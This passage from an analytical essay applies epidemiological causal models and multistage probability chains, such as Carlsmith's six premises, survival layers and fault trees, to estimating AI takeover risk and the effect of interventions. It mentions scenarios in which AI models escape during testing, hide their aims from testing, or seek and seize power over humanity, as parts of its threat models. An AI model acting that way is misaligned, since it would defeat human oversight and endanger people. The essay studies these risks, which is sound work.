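*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the risks for people with only one of the factors, and *R*₁₂ is the risk for people with both. If the result is negative, the limit is zero. Lee applies the formula to a study of high blood pressure. The risk was 14.7% for people aged 40 or over who were not overweight, 11.1% for overweight people under 40, and 27.2% for overweight people aged 40 or over. The lower limit is 4.1%, so pies that contain both factors account for at least 15% of the risk in the last group. They could account for all of it, and the sample was small enough that even the 15% might be due to chance.

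A study of almost 5,000 people left a range of 15% to 100%, and AI catastrophes have never happened, so nobody should expect data to settle their sets of causes. The sets in the 100-futures example could only come from argument and expert judgement. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a review of methods in epidemiology, likewise describes Rothman's model as more important for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences from data.

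Some epidemiologists have therefore asked whether the model is worth the trouble. *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary* (Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz, 2010) reports that the epidemiologist Charlie Poole doubted that the subject needed anything deeper than a comparison of outcomes with and without an exposure. Suzuki thinks the two approaches answer different questions. The comparison shows what would happen if something changed, while the pies explain why the outcome happens. The pies also have a practical advantage for AI risk. Three interventions can be present or absent in eight combinations, and an expert who guesses a separate risk for each may well produce figures that contradict one another. The four rows of the first table are enough to calculate all eight risks.

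### Causes that only raise the odds

In this model, a set of causes makes a catastrophe *inevitable*, which may seem unrealistic. But the model leaves some room for chance, because nobody knows whether the unknown slice will be in place. Lee therefore describes it as partly deterministic and partly stochastic.

*Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) goes further and makes the outcome itself probabilistic. Each person has a probability of falling ill under each combination of exposures, so the same person in the same circumstances could fall ill or stay well. The 100 futures can be read the same way. If a misaligned model and lax rules occur together in 40 futures and lead to catastrophe with a probability of 20% each time, the expected number of catastrophes from this set is still 8.

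The model can also include interventions that work only some of the time. If governance removes the lax rules in a random half of the futures, it prevents 6 catastrophes on average instead of 12. The model is less suited to causes that vary by degree, such as security. An analyst who divides security into five levels, rather than just weak and strong, will need many more sets.

### Playing a part and making the difference

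Greenland and Robins distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. The *excess fraction* is the usual attributable fraction, and the 60%, 40% and 60% are all excess fractions. The *etiologic fraction* is the share of cases in which the exposure played a part, including cases that would have occurred within the period anyway.

The excess fraction and the etiologic fraction can differ widely. In the example of the 24 soldiers with leukemia, where the radiation made every case occur five years early, the excess fraction is 25% and the etiologic fraction is 100%. If the radiation instead caused a mutation in only six soldiers and had no effect on the others, the etiologic fraction is also 25%. The number of cases is the same either way, and Greenland and Robins point out that a larger study would not determine which happened.

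*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) explains the distinction in terms of pies. An exposure plays a part in a case if it belongs to the first pie completed. It makes the difference only if, without it, the person would not have completed another pie before the end of the study. Greenland and Robins give the example of a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet killed him, but he might have died almost as soon without it.

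The two fractions are equal in the 100 futures because no future contains two complete sets of causes. If some futures did, a misaligned model could play a part in 12 catastrophes, but alignment would prevent fewer than 12 of them. A funder who wants to lower the total risk needs the excess fraction, which is also easier to estimate.

Confusing the two also leads people to overstate their ignorance. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that the major known risk factors for breast cancer have an attributable fraction of about 25%, and that some people have inferred that the other 75% of cases have nothing to do with known causes. This doesn't follow, because the known factors may have contributed to many of those cases even if the cases would have occurred without them.

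### How to list the sets for AI

Once an analyst has chosen the outcome, the period and the baseline, building a table like the one for the 100 futures takes six steps.

1. **Describe one concrete way the catastrophe could happen and work backwards.** At each point, ask what had to be in place for the next event to follow. A forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis offers a starting point for dangerous technologies. Someone develops hazardous knowledge, it spreads, someone puts it to use, harm follows, and civilization collapses and fails to recover.
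2. **Look for shortcuts.** Convergence Analysis warns that some disasters skip steps. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory by accident, although nobody spread the knowledge or meant to release anything. Similarly, an AI model could escape during testing, before any company decides to deploy it. A shortcut usually needs a set of its own, because an intervention aimed at the missing step will not prevent it.
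3. **Define each component narrowly.** *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* points out that being over 15 could count as a "risk factor" for breast cancer with an attributable fraction of 100%. "Advanced AI exists" would be just as uninformative. "Employees can copy the model's weights without a second person's approval" is better, because someone could check it and change it.
4. **Remove needless members.** Take one component out of the set, keep the others, and ask whether the catastrophe would still happen. If so, leave that component out and test the shorter set in the same way. Stop when removing any remaining member would prevent the catastrophe.
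5. **Look for sets that an intervention would create.** Gatto and Campbell's diagrams include a pie that needs the *absence* of the exposure, so that removing the exposure can cause disease. A law that requires companies to share their models with outside testers might give thieves another place to steal them from.
6. **Assign a number of futures to each set, and some to causes that nobody has thought of.** Then mark which components each intervention removes and count the catastrophes it prevents.

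The fourth step needs care. Suppose an analyst starts with a single set that contains a misaligned model, weak security and lax rules. If security were fixed, a company could still deploy the model under the lax rules, so weak security seems unnecessary. If the rules were fixed but security stayed weak, the model could escape, so lax rules seem unnecessary too. Removing both would be a mistake, because a misaligned model on a secure computer under strict rules causes no catastrophe in this example. The original set combines two sets, which are the first two rows of the table. To find both, the analyst has to return to the original set after the first test and start again with a different component.

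Leaving an unnecessary cause in a set can badly distort the results. If the analyst kept weak security in the set for the 8 futures in which a company deploys the model, security would appear to prevent 16 catastrophes instead of 8. Its single effect would rise from 40% to 80%, making it look like the best of the three interventions when it is the weakest.

The completed list will still have gaps. Convergence Analysis did not design its diagrams for slow catastrophes, or for feedback such as a smaller disaster that makes people more careful. An analyst who expects such a disaster to change the rules should add it as a separate condition, because rules that are lax at the start of the period may be stricter by the time the danger arrives.

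## Write the takeover argument as a chain of stages

A set of causes specifies what a catastrophe needs, but not how likely those things are to come together. Many arguments about AI takeover supply the probabilities by putting the conditions in order and asking about each in turn. This *multistage method* treats one route as a chain of *stages*, all of which must occur for the route to end in catastrophe, and multiplies their probabilities:

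$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2) \times \dots$$

Every probability after the first assumes that all the earlier stages have happened, and leaving out that assumption can make the answer very wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company builds a misaligned model, and that a misaligned model would escape 20% of the time and an aligned one 2% of the time. The chance that the company builds a misaligned model and it escapes is 0.5 × 20%, or 10%. Using the average escape rate across both kinds of model, 11%, would give 5.5%.

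### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this method to one kind of takeover by 2070. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

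| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
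| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and warned readers not to put too much confidence in the figures. Multiplying low estimates for every premise gave about 1%, and multiplying high estimates gave about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

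In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change has no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell from it which stage he had come to see as more likely. In his latest statement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote that he was "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than the median person at Anthropic, the AI company he was joining.

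The six figures are therefore out of date, the first two probably most of all. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post that updates an earlier, similar chain, raises the chance that human-level AI is coming soon from 85% to 95%, citing the progress of AI agents since mid-2025. That change alone multiplies the final risk by 95/85, an increase of about 12%. In Carlsmith's chain, treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other four unchanged would nearly double the product, to 9.9%.

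### Other people's numbers for the same chain

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked at the time, asked other researchers to give their own probabilities for the premises. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers. In 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, who made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives a selection. The last column is the total probability that each person or group stated, which may not equal the product of the probabilities for the premises.

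| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
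| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Another reviewer, Nate Soares, merged the premises into three and arrived at more than 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's figure. The totals differ so much that their average would mean very little. The separate columns are more useful because they show where the reviewers disagree.

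The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises. Multiplying their first four medians gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to his 13.5%. They disagreed much more about whether such damage would lead to permanent disempowerment, which he thought 40% likely and they thought 5% likely. They also doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he considers that premise more about ethics than forecasting. Their answers made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but their written arguments did not persuade him much.

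Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the total risk at 2%, but Wallace doubted that anyone would build the systems by 2070, while the engineer doubted that deployed systems would do great damage. If a government could guarantee that the fourth probability, the one for great damage, never exceeded 10%, Wallace's estimate of the total would fall by almost nine tenths. The engineer's would not change, because the engineer already puts that probability at 10%. The two therefore have good reason to fund different interventions, even though they agree on the total risk.

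The superforecasters' product of 0.2% is lower than their stated 1% partly because multiplying the median answers for each stage can give a different result from taking the median of each person's product. For example, three forecasters might judge a two-stage chain at 80% and 20%, 20% and 80%, and 20% and 20%. Their products are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median product is 16%. But the median answer for each stage is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. Multiplying each person's chain first and then taking the median avoids this problem. Gaps within one person's answers, such as Kokotajlo's 44% and 65%, must have another explanation, which may be the common criticism that chains understate risk.

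### Reading off the effect of an intervention

Carlsmith left interventions out of his report, but we can use the chain to make a simple estimate of an intervention's effect on takeover risk. We identify the stage it acts on, change that stage's probability, and multiply the probabilities of all the stages again.

It isn't always obvious which stage an intervention affects. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes progress on making systems safe, evaluation of their risks, and restraint in building more capable ones. Safety progress belongs mainly at the third premise and restraint at the first two. Risk evaluation fits best at the fourth, since a company that knows a system is dangerous can decline to deploy it. Computer security matters at the fifth, because a system seeking more power has to get past existing defences to steal money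 or computing capacity. Laws can act at almost any stage. A licensing rule might stop a deployment, while an emergency power to shut down data centres would matter only after something had gone wrong.

Suppose a new training method halves the third probability, from 40% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the product falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Reducing any one probability in the chain reduces the risk from the whole route by the same proportion, whatever the other probabilities are. Two people who disagree about every other premise can therefore agree that the method halves the risk from this route, as long as they agree that it halves the third probability.

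The absolute reduction does depend on the other stages. If the first two premises were certain, the same method would lower the risk from 9.9% to 4.9%, a drop of nearly twice as many percentage points. It also matters whether an advocate describes the effect on a stage in percentage points or as a proportion. Taking 10 points off the second premise (80% to 70%) cuts the route's risk by an eighth, while taking 10 points off the third (40% to 30%) cuts it by a quarter.

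The remaining step, which is easy to skip, is to check whether the other probabilities still hold. A later stage's probability applies to the worlds that get that far, and an intervention changes which worlds those are. Suppose the worlds where the third premise is true come in two equally common kinds. In the mild kind, ordinary testing catches many problems, and the chance of a trillion-dollar failure is 50%. In the stubborn kind, systems hide their aims and the chance is 80%. The average is the 65% in Carlsmith's chain. A training method that solves the mild problems and none of the stubborn ones halves the third probability. But all the worlds that remain are stubborn, so the fourth probability rises to 80%:

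$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.20 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 = 3.2\%$$

The method has cut the risk by 38%, not 50%, although it made no individual world more dangerous. I expect this pattern to be common, since people usually solve the easier problems first.

An intervention can also change what people do at another stage. Carlsmith has doubts about the fourth premise partly because he expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people before the large ones. A measure that prevented only the small failures would remove some of those warnings and could raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth stages. The training method could also affect an earlier stage if it makes AI agents more reliable and so more profitable, which increases the incentive to build them. If this raised the probability of the second premise from 80% to 90%, the method's original 50% reduction would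 shrink to 44%.

### Two cuts of 50% make 75%

Now suppose that the training method halves the third probability and a licensing law halves the fourth. The risk falls from 5.1% to 2.6% and then to 1.3%. A quarter of it is left, so the joint reduction is 75%, whereas adding the two single effects would give 100%. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the relative reductions, the joint reduction is

$$1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)$$

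The second intervention always has less risk left to reduce. Each of the two removes 2.6 points if it comes first but only 1.3 if it comes second.

Relative reductions multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. An analyst who wants effects that add up can therefore use a logarithmic scale. A convenient unit is the *halving*, which is the logarithm to base 2 of the risk ratio with the sign reversed:

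$$\text{halvings} = -\log_2(\text{risk ratio})$$

| Relative reduction | Risk ratio | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| 96% | 0.04 | 4.64 |

Three interventions that cut the risk by 20%, 50% and 90% are equal to 0.32, 1 and 3.32 halvings. Together they make 4.64 halvings, which reduces the risk by 96%. Adding the percentages directly would give 160%, which is impossible.

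The same scale can show how much each premise contributes to a disagreement. The products of Carlsmith's and Thorstad's chains differ by a factor of about 230,000, or nearly 18 halvings. The third premise accounts for 8.6 of these and the fifth for 6.3. Agreeing on when advanced AI will arrive would barely narrow the gap, because their answers to the first premise differ by only 0.2 halvings.

However, halvings add up only if each intervention has the same proportional effect whether or not the others are in place, and the example of the stubborn worlds shows that this isn't always true. An intervention that makes a stage impossible counts as infinitely many halvings. Each successive halving also removes less risk than the one before. The first in Carlsmith's chain removes 2.6 percentage points and the fourth removes only 0.3, so a funder comparing costs and benefits has to convert halvings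 back to percentage points.

### The same chain told as survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the argument round. They ask how humanity might survive and find four main ways, which they treat as layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Each layer also points to a different policy:

| Layer | How humanity survives | What the authors recommend if this is the best hope |
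|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Little against extinction; work on lesser harms such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Fund alignment research, and treat AI systems as partners |
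| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Fund tools for detection and shutdown |

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on, and four tails in a row mean destruction. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances that each layer works when all the earlier ones have failed, then

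$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-t)(1-c)(1-a)(1-o)$$

(The caption of their own table multiplies the chances of success, but the totals in the table correctly use the chances of failure.) They work through five characters:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
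| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

At each layer, the pessimist thinks failure is nine times as likely as the strong optimist does. Over four layers, this becomes a factor of 6,561 in the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that disagreements that seem modest at each layer compound into large ones, and that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger needs great confidence in particular layers. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens, and puts the chance of destruction below 5%. They have to believe that, if neither does, there is at least a 90% chance that alignment or oversight would work.

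Mathematically, this is the same kind of chain as Carlsmith's, because each layer's failure is a stage. He also wrote a survival version of his argument with three premises: a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems, failing that a 65% chance that safe ones are not much harder to build, and failing that an 80% chance that the dangerous ones do not disempower humanity. The chance that all three fail is 4.6%, close to his original figure. He did not think this was much of a test for bias, because he was already used to his original six premises.

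However, the totals from the two models are not comparable, because Carlsmith's chain ends in 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction.

The survival version makes it easier to see that an intervention lowers the risk by the same proportion as it lowers a layer's chance of *failure*. Improving oversight from 90% to 95% halves the risk, and so does improving it from 10% to 55%. For the alignment fan, 10 more points on alignment would lower the chance of doom by a fifth, while 10 more points on the technical plateau would lower it by only a ninth. Extra points reduce the risk most at the layer that already works best, although they may also be hardest to gain there.

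Cappelen and colleagues also describe how strengthening one layer might weaken another. In their scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a later system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If better oversight improved the moderate optimist's last layer from 50% to 60%, the chance of doom would fall from 6.25% to 5%. But if the resulting lack of accidents also cut the chance of a ban from 50% to 40%, the chance of doom would rise back to 6%, erasing most of the benefit.

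They infer from this that people who hope for a ban have some reason to prefer liability after an accident to licences that prevent it. They admit that the effect is hard to estimate and do not claim that any particular accident should be allowed to happen. The inference seems to me a weak guide to policy. It depends on an accident frightening enough to produce a worldwide ban but small enough to survive, and the accident's harm is much more certain than the ban.

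### Stages that can happen in more than one way

A single stage may come about in several ways, which a plain chain doesn't show. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early model that deals with this by using a *fault tree*, a diagram that risk analysts have also applied to the safety of nuclear power plants. The catastrophe is at the top, and the conditions that could produce it are below. An AND gate means that all the conditions beneath it must hold, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

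The catastrophe in this model involves a "seed AI" that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It happens only if six conditions all hold: such a takeoff is possible, someone builds the seed AI, containment fails, humans fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from causing harm. These conditions form a chain, but the tree branches below them because some can be met in several ways. A seed AI might have a novel design or copy a human brain, for example, and an attempt at safe goals might fail because of a mistaken theory, a coding error or sabotage.

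An intervention on one branch of an OR gate lowers the probability of the whole stage by a smaller percentage than it lowers the probability of that branch. Suppose containment can fail in two independent ways, with probabilities of 30% and 20%. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Halving the first probability to 15% lowers this to 32%. The stage is then 27% less likely, so the risk from the whole route also falls by 27%.

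Choosing the wrong gate can matter more than any of the probabilities. If two safeguards each fail 30% of the time, independently, an OR gate gives a 51% chance of failure and an AND gate gives 9%. Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about which gate applies to containment. They write that it fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate this as an AI that takes off *and* is not contained. Elsewhere they acknowledge that nobody knew whether safe goals would require measures before takeoff, during it, or both, so they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability.

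Barrett and Baum attached five interventions to the tree: review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AI systems, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Each has arrows to the events it could influence. Review boards have a separate arrow to every type of seed AI, because a board might easily spot a large dedicated project but miss one that grew out of existing networks. Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, so a single percentage for its effect would summarize up to 30 different effects. Barrett and Baum did not estimate any of these effects, because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research.

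### One chain and many sets

A chain and a sufficient cause are both conjunctions, because every stage or component cause has to be present and removing any one prevents the outcome. A chain covers one route to catastrophe, while the causal model includes all the sets of causes that an analyst can identify. The conditions in a chain also have an order and a probability each, whereas a set is only a list of the conditions the catastrophe needs.

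Take the 100 futures from the earlier example, 20 of which end in catastrophe. In eight of them, a company deploys a misaligned model under lax rules. Suppose that the model is misaligned in 50 futures, that the rules are lax in 80% of those, and that catastrophe follows in 20% of the cases where both are true. The chain is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, which gives the same 8%. But someone who relied on this chain alone would badly misjudge all three interventions:

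| Intervention | Share of this chain's risk removed | Share of the total risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 100% | 60% |
| Security | 0% | 40% |
| Governance | 100% | 60% |

Security seems useless because this chain contains no theft and no escape.

A single chain does not work well for everything. Sienicki and Sienicki object that multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, in every case would obscure how the mechanisms differ. A thief with a stolen model does not need the model to be misaligned, so a chain with misalignment as a stage cannot include the theft. Broadening the stage to "misaligned or stolen" would include both, but would then require knowing how much of that stage each intervention removes, which is what the separate sets are used to work out.

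## Add the other routes and test the chain

A chain covers a single route, so even a perfect chain gives only a lower bound on the total risk. Critics of the multistage method also think its users usually underestimate the risk from that route.

If some of a chain's probabilities are too low, an intervention removes more percentage points of risk than estimated. If the chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe, an intervention that acts only on the route it describes removes a smaller *share* of the total risk than estimated.

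### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known criticism comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a probability of 50%, for about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

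The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence than Trump's success, because it concerns the chance of the later stages once the earlier ones have happened, which is what the method requires. Trump's success would prove little by itself, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast might have been reasonable at the start.

Yudkowsky describes three errors. The first is failing to adjust the later probabilities to assume that the earlier stages have happened. Silver had probably imagined the Trump of 2015 collecting delegates, not a Trump who had already won a series of primaries. Even people who know they should adjust tend to adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

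The second error is avoiding probabilities close to 100%. To match the markets' 74%, Silver would have had to give about 90% to one of the last two stages and about 80% to the other, which would have sounded overconfident in 2015. If people give middling probabilities for every stage, anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into more stages. The third error is ignoring other ways to reach the same outcome, though Yudkowsky doubts this mattered much in Silver's case.

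The first error can be large when the stages share a hidden cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is careless about AI. Each of six stages has an 80% chance of happening if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Each stage then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But the true risk is the average of 0.8⁶ and 0.2⁶, which is 13%. Each stage that happens makes it more likely that the world is careless, so the correct probabilities, given the earlier stages, are 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%.

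### Soares against Carlsmith

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) applied this criticism to Carlsmith's six premises. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages, the product drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that it came mostly from the method.

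Soares also tested himself. He estimated 77% from three merged premises, but when he quickly put numbers on all six, the product was 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the bias. His 69% also shows that an estimate with six stages doesn't have to be low. The number of stages can't explain why he and Carlsmith differ so much, since both answered the same six questions.

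Carlsmith lists the same three biases in his own report and calls his estimates lower bounds, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises are false. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity. But he warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

In his replies, which appear alongside Soares's comments, he adds that some claims do need many conditions, such as the prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. The task is to find out how many separate conditions a claim has. If one underlying factor drives several stages, that factor should be a premise. In the example of careless and careful worlds, the chain would start with "the world is careless", at 50%, followed by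 six stages at 80%, which gives the correct 13%. The new chain also shows that making careless worlds careful is a possible intervention, which the original six stages hid.

People still disagree about how much such a factor matters in the real argument. Carlsmith saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when advanced AI arrives. But he was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because AI is more likely to be able to disempower everyone in a world where it does a trillion dollars of damage. Soares thinks few systems could do that much damage without also being able to disempower everyone.

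Carlsmith did not think missing routes came close to accounting for half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they accounted for half, his 5% estimate would only rise to 10%. Most of the gap between 5% and 77% must therefore come from the probabilities assigned to the stages, not from missing routes of this kind.

Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that he had adjusted each probability for the earlier stages and had found only one likely path to success. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. That is fair, because one forecast about Trump can't show that chains usually give probabilities that are too low. The multiplication rule is correct, so a critic of a particular chain should be able to say which probability is wrong or which route is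 missing.

### The same numbers for doom and for survival

Suppose a catastrophe needs six stages, each with a 70% probability if the earlier ones have happened. The risk is 0.7⁶, or 12%. Suppose instead that *survival* needs six conditions, each with a 70% probability if the earlier ones hold. Humanity then has a 12% chance of surviving, so the risk is 88%.

In a *conjunctive* model of risk, several conditions must all hold for the disaster to happen, while in a *disjunctive* model any one of several failures is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on an online forum, points out that the disaster is at most as likely as its least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as likely as the most likely failure in a disjunctive one.

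To choose between the models, an analyst has to consider the mixed cases, such as whether a catastrophe follows if the rules are lax but alignment succeeds. If each of six things can go well or badly, there are 64 combinations. In the conjunctive model only one of them ends in catastrophe, and in the disjunctive model all but one do. Most real arguments probably lie between the two. The reference page gives a mixed form in which the catastrophe happens if conditions 1 and 2 both hold or if condition 3 holds.

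Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his comments he sketches an argument with three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not his own estimates, multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that the result depends on whether survival needs all three, since humanity might survive with less time or a less competent research community.

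Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives a longer list of conditions for survival. For example, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the leading organization has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%. He concedes that the conditions are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the conditions' individual probabilities. He remains pessimistic because he doubts that humanity is that competent.

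A commenter, titotal, raised a different objection, that the list assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. This resembles Carlsmith's point about mixed cases. If people could contain such a system, some futures would fail Soares's conditions and still turn out well.

A long list of ways to fail can also inflate an estimate. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 2%, so the total risk is 20%. Someone who estimates each route at 5%, which sounds modest, will get a total of 50%. According to the post, people rarely write out such a sum. They are more likely to say that "the case for X is disjunctive" and leave readers to imagine a large total.

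It therefore helps to write out both a chain of steps leading to the catastrophe and a list of what survival requires. If one person's answers give a 5% risk from the chain and 78% from the list, averaging the two would hide a mistake. Either the person's probabilities are inconsistent, or the chain or the list includes something that isn't necessary.

### Closing one of several routes

Suppose a catastrophe can happen by two independent routes, each with a probability of 50%. Humanity survives only if neither route leads to catastrophe, so the probability of survival is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and the total risk is 75%. An intervention that closes one route lowers the risk by 25 points, to 50%. Two interventions that together close both routes lower it by 75 points, to zero, which is more than the 50-point sum of their separate effects.

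The first intervention removes 25 points and the second removes 50, because some futures are safe only once both routes are closed. Along a chain, the second intervention removes less than the first.

With independent routes of probability *p*₁ and *p*₂, the total risk is

$$p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2$$

and closing the first route lowers it by

$$p_1(1-p_2)$$

Closing a route saves only the futures in which the other route would not have led to catastrophe anyway.

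In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in which one risk is nine times as large as another, but eliminating it lowers the total risk by 81 times as much. The two risks are independent, one 10% and the other 90%, so the total is 91%. Eliminating the smaller risk leaves 90%, a reduction of 1 point, while eliminating the larger leaves 10%, a reduction of 81 points.

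If someone thinks one route to catastrophe is very likely, blocking another route will lower their estimate of the total risk only slightly. Suppose that misuse of AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, misalignment has a 90% chance, and the two are independent. Preventing all misuse then lowers the total risk by 2 percentage points. If misalignment has only a 5% chance, preventing all misuse lowers the total by 19 points. So two people who agree about the risk from misuse can still disagree about how much preventing it would help.

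Most people find this structure difficult. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the combined chance to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings it only to 3.2%, even though that increase is eight times as large in percentage points.

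In the first experiment, 783 people each divided imaginary budgets of $100 million among three independent risks. The participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce its probability. They tended to spread the money too evenly, putting too little into the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Descriptions that emphasized survival did not remove this pattern.

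The effect is small when all the risks are small. With independent risks of 10% and 5%, the total is 14.5%. Closing only the first route lowers the total by 9.5 points, and closing only the second lowers it by 4.5. These reductions sum to 14 points, close to the 14.5 from closing both. Readers who put every route below about 10% can usually ignore the effect, unless there are many routes.

### Exclusive and correlated routes

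The routes to AI catastrophe are probably not independent, though assuming independence simplifies the calculation. In general, closing the first route lowers the total risk by *p*₁ minus the probability that both routes would lead to catastrophe. The table keeps the probability of each route at 50% and changes only how often they coincide.

| How the routes are related | Both would happen | Total risk | Saved by closing one | Sum of single effects | Saved by closing both |
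|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0% | 100% | 50 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Independent | 25% | 75% | 25 points | 50 points | 75 points |
| Strongly correlated | 40% | 60% | 10 points | 20 points | 60 points |
| Always together | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points |

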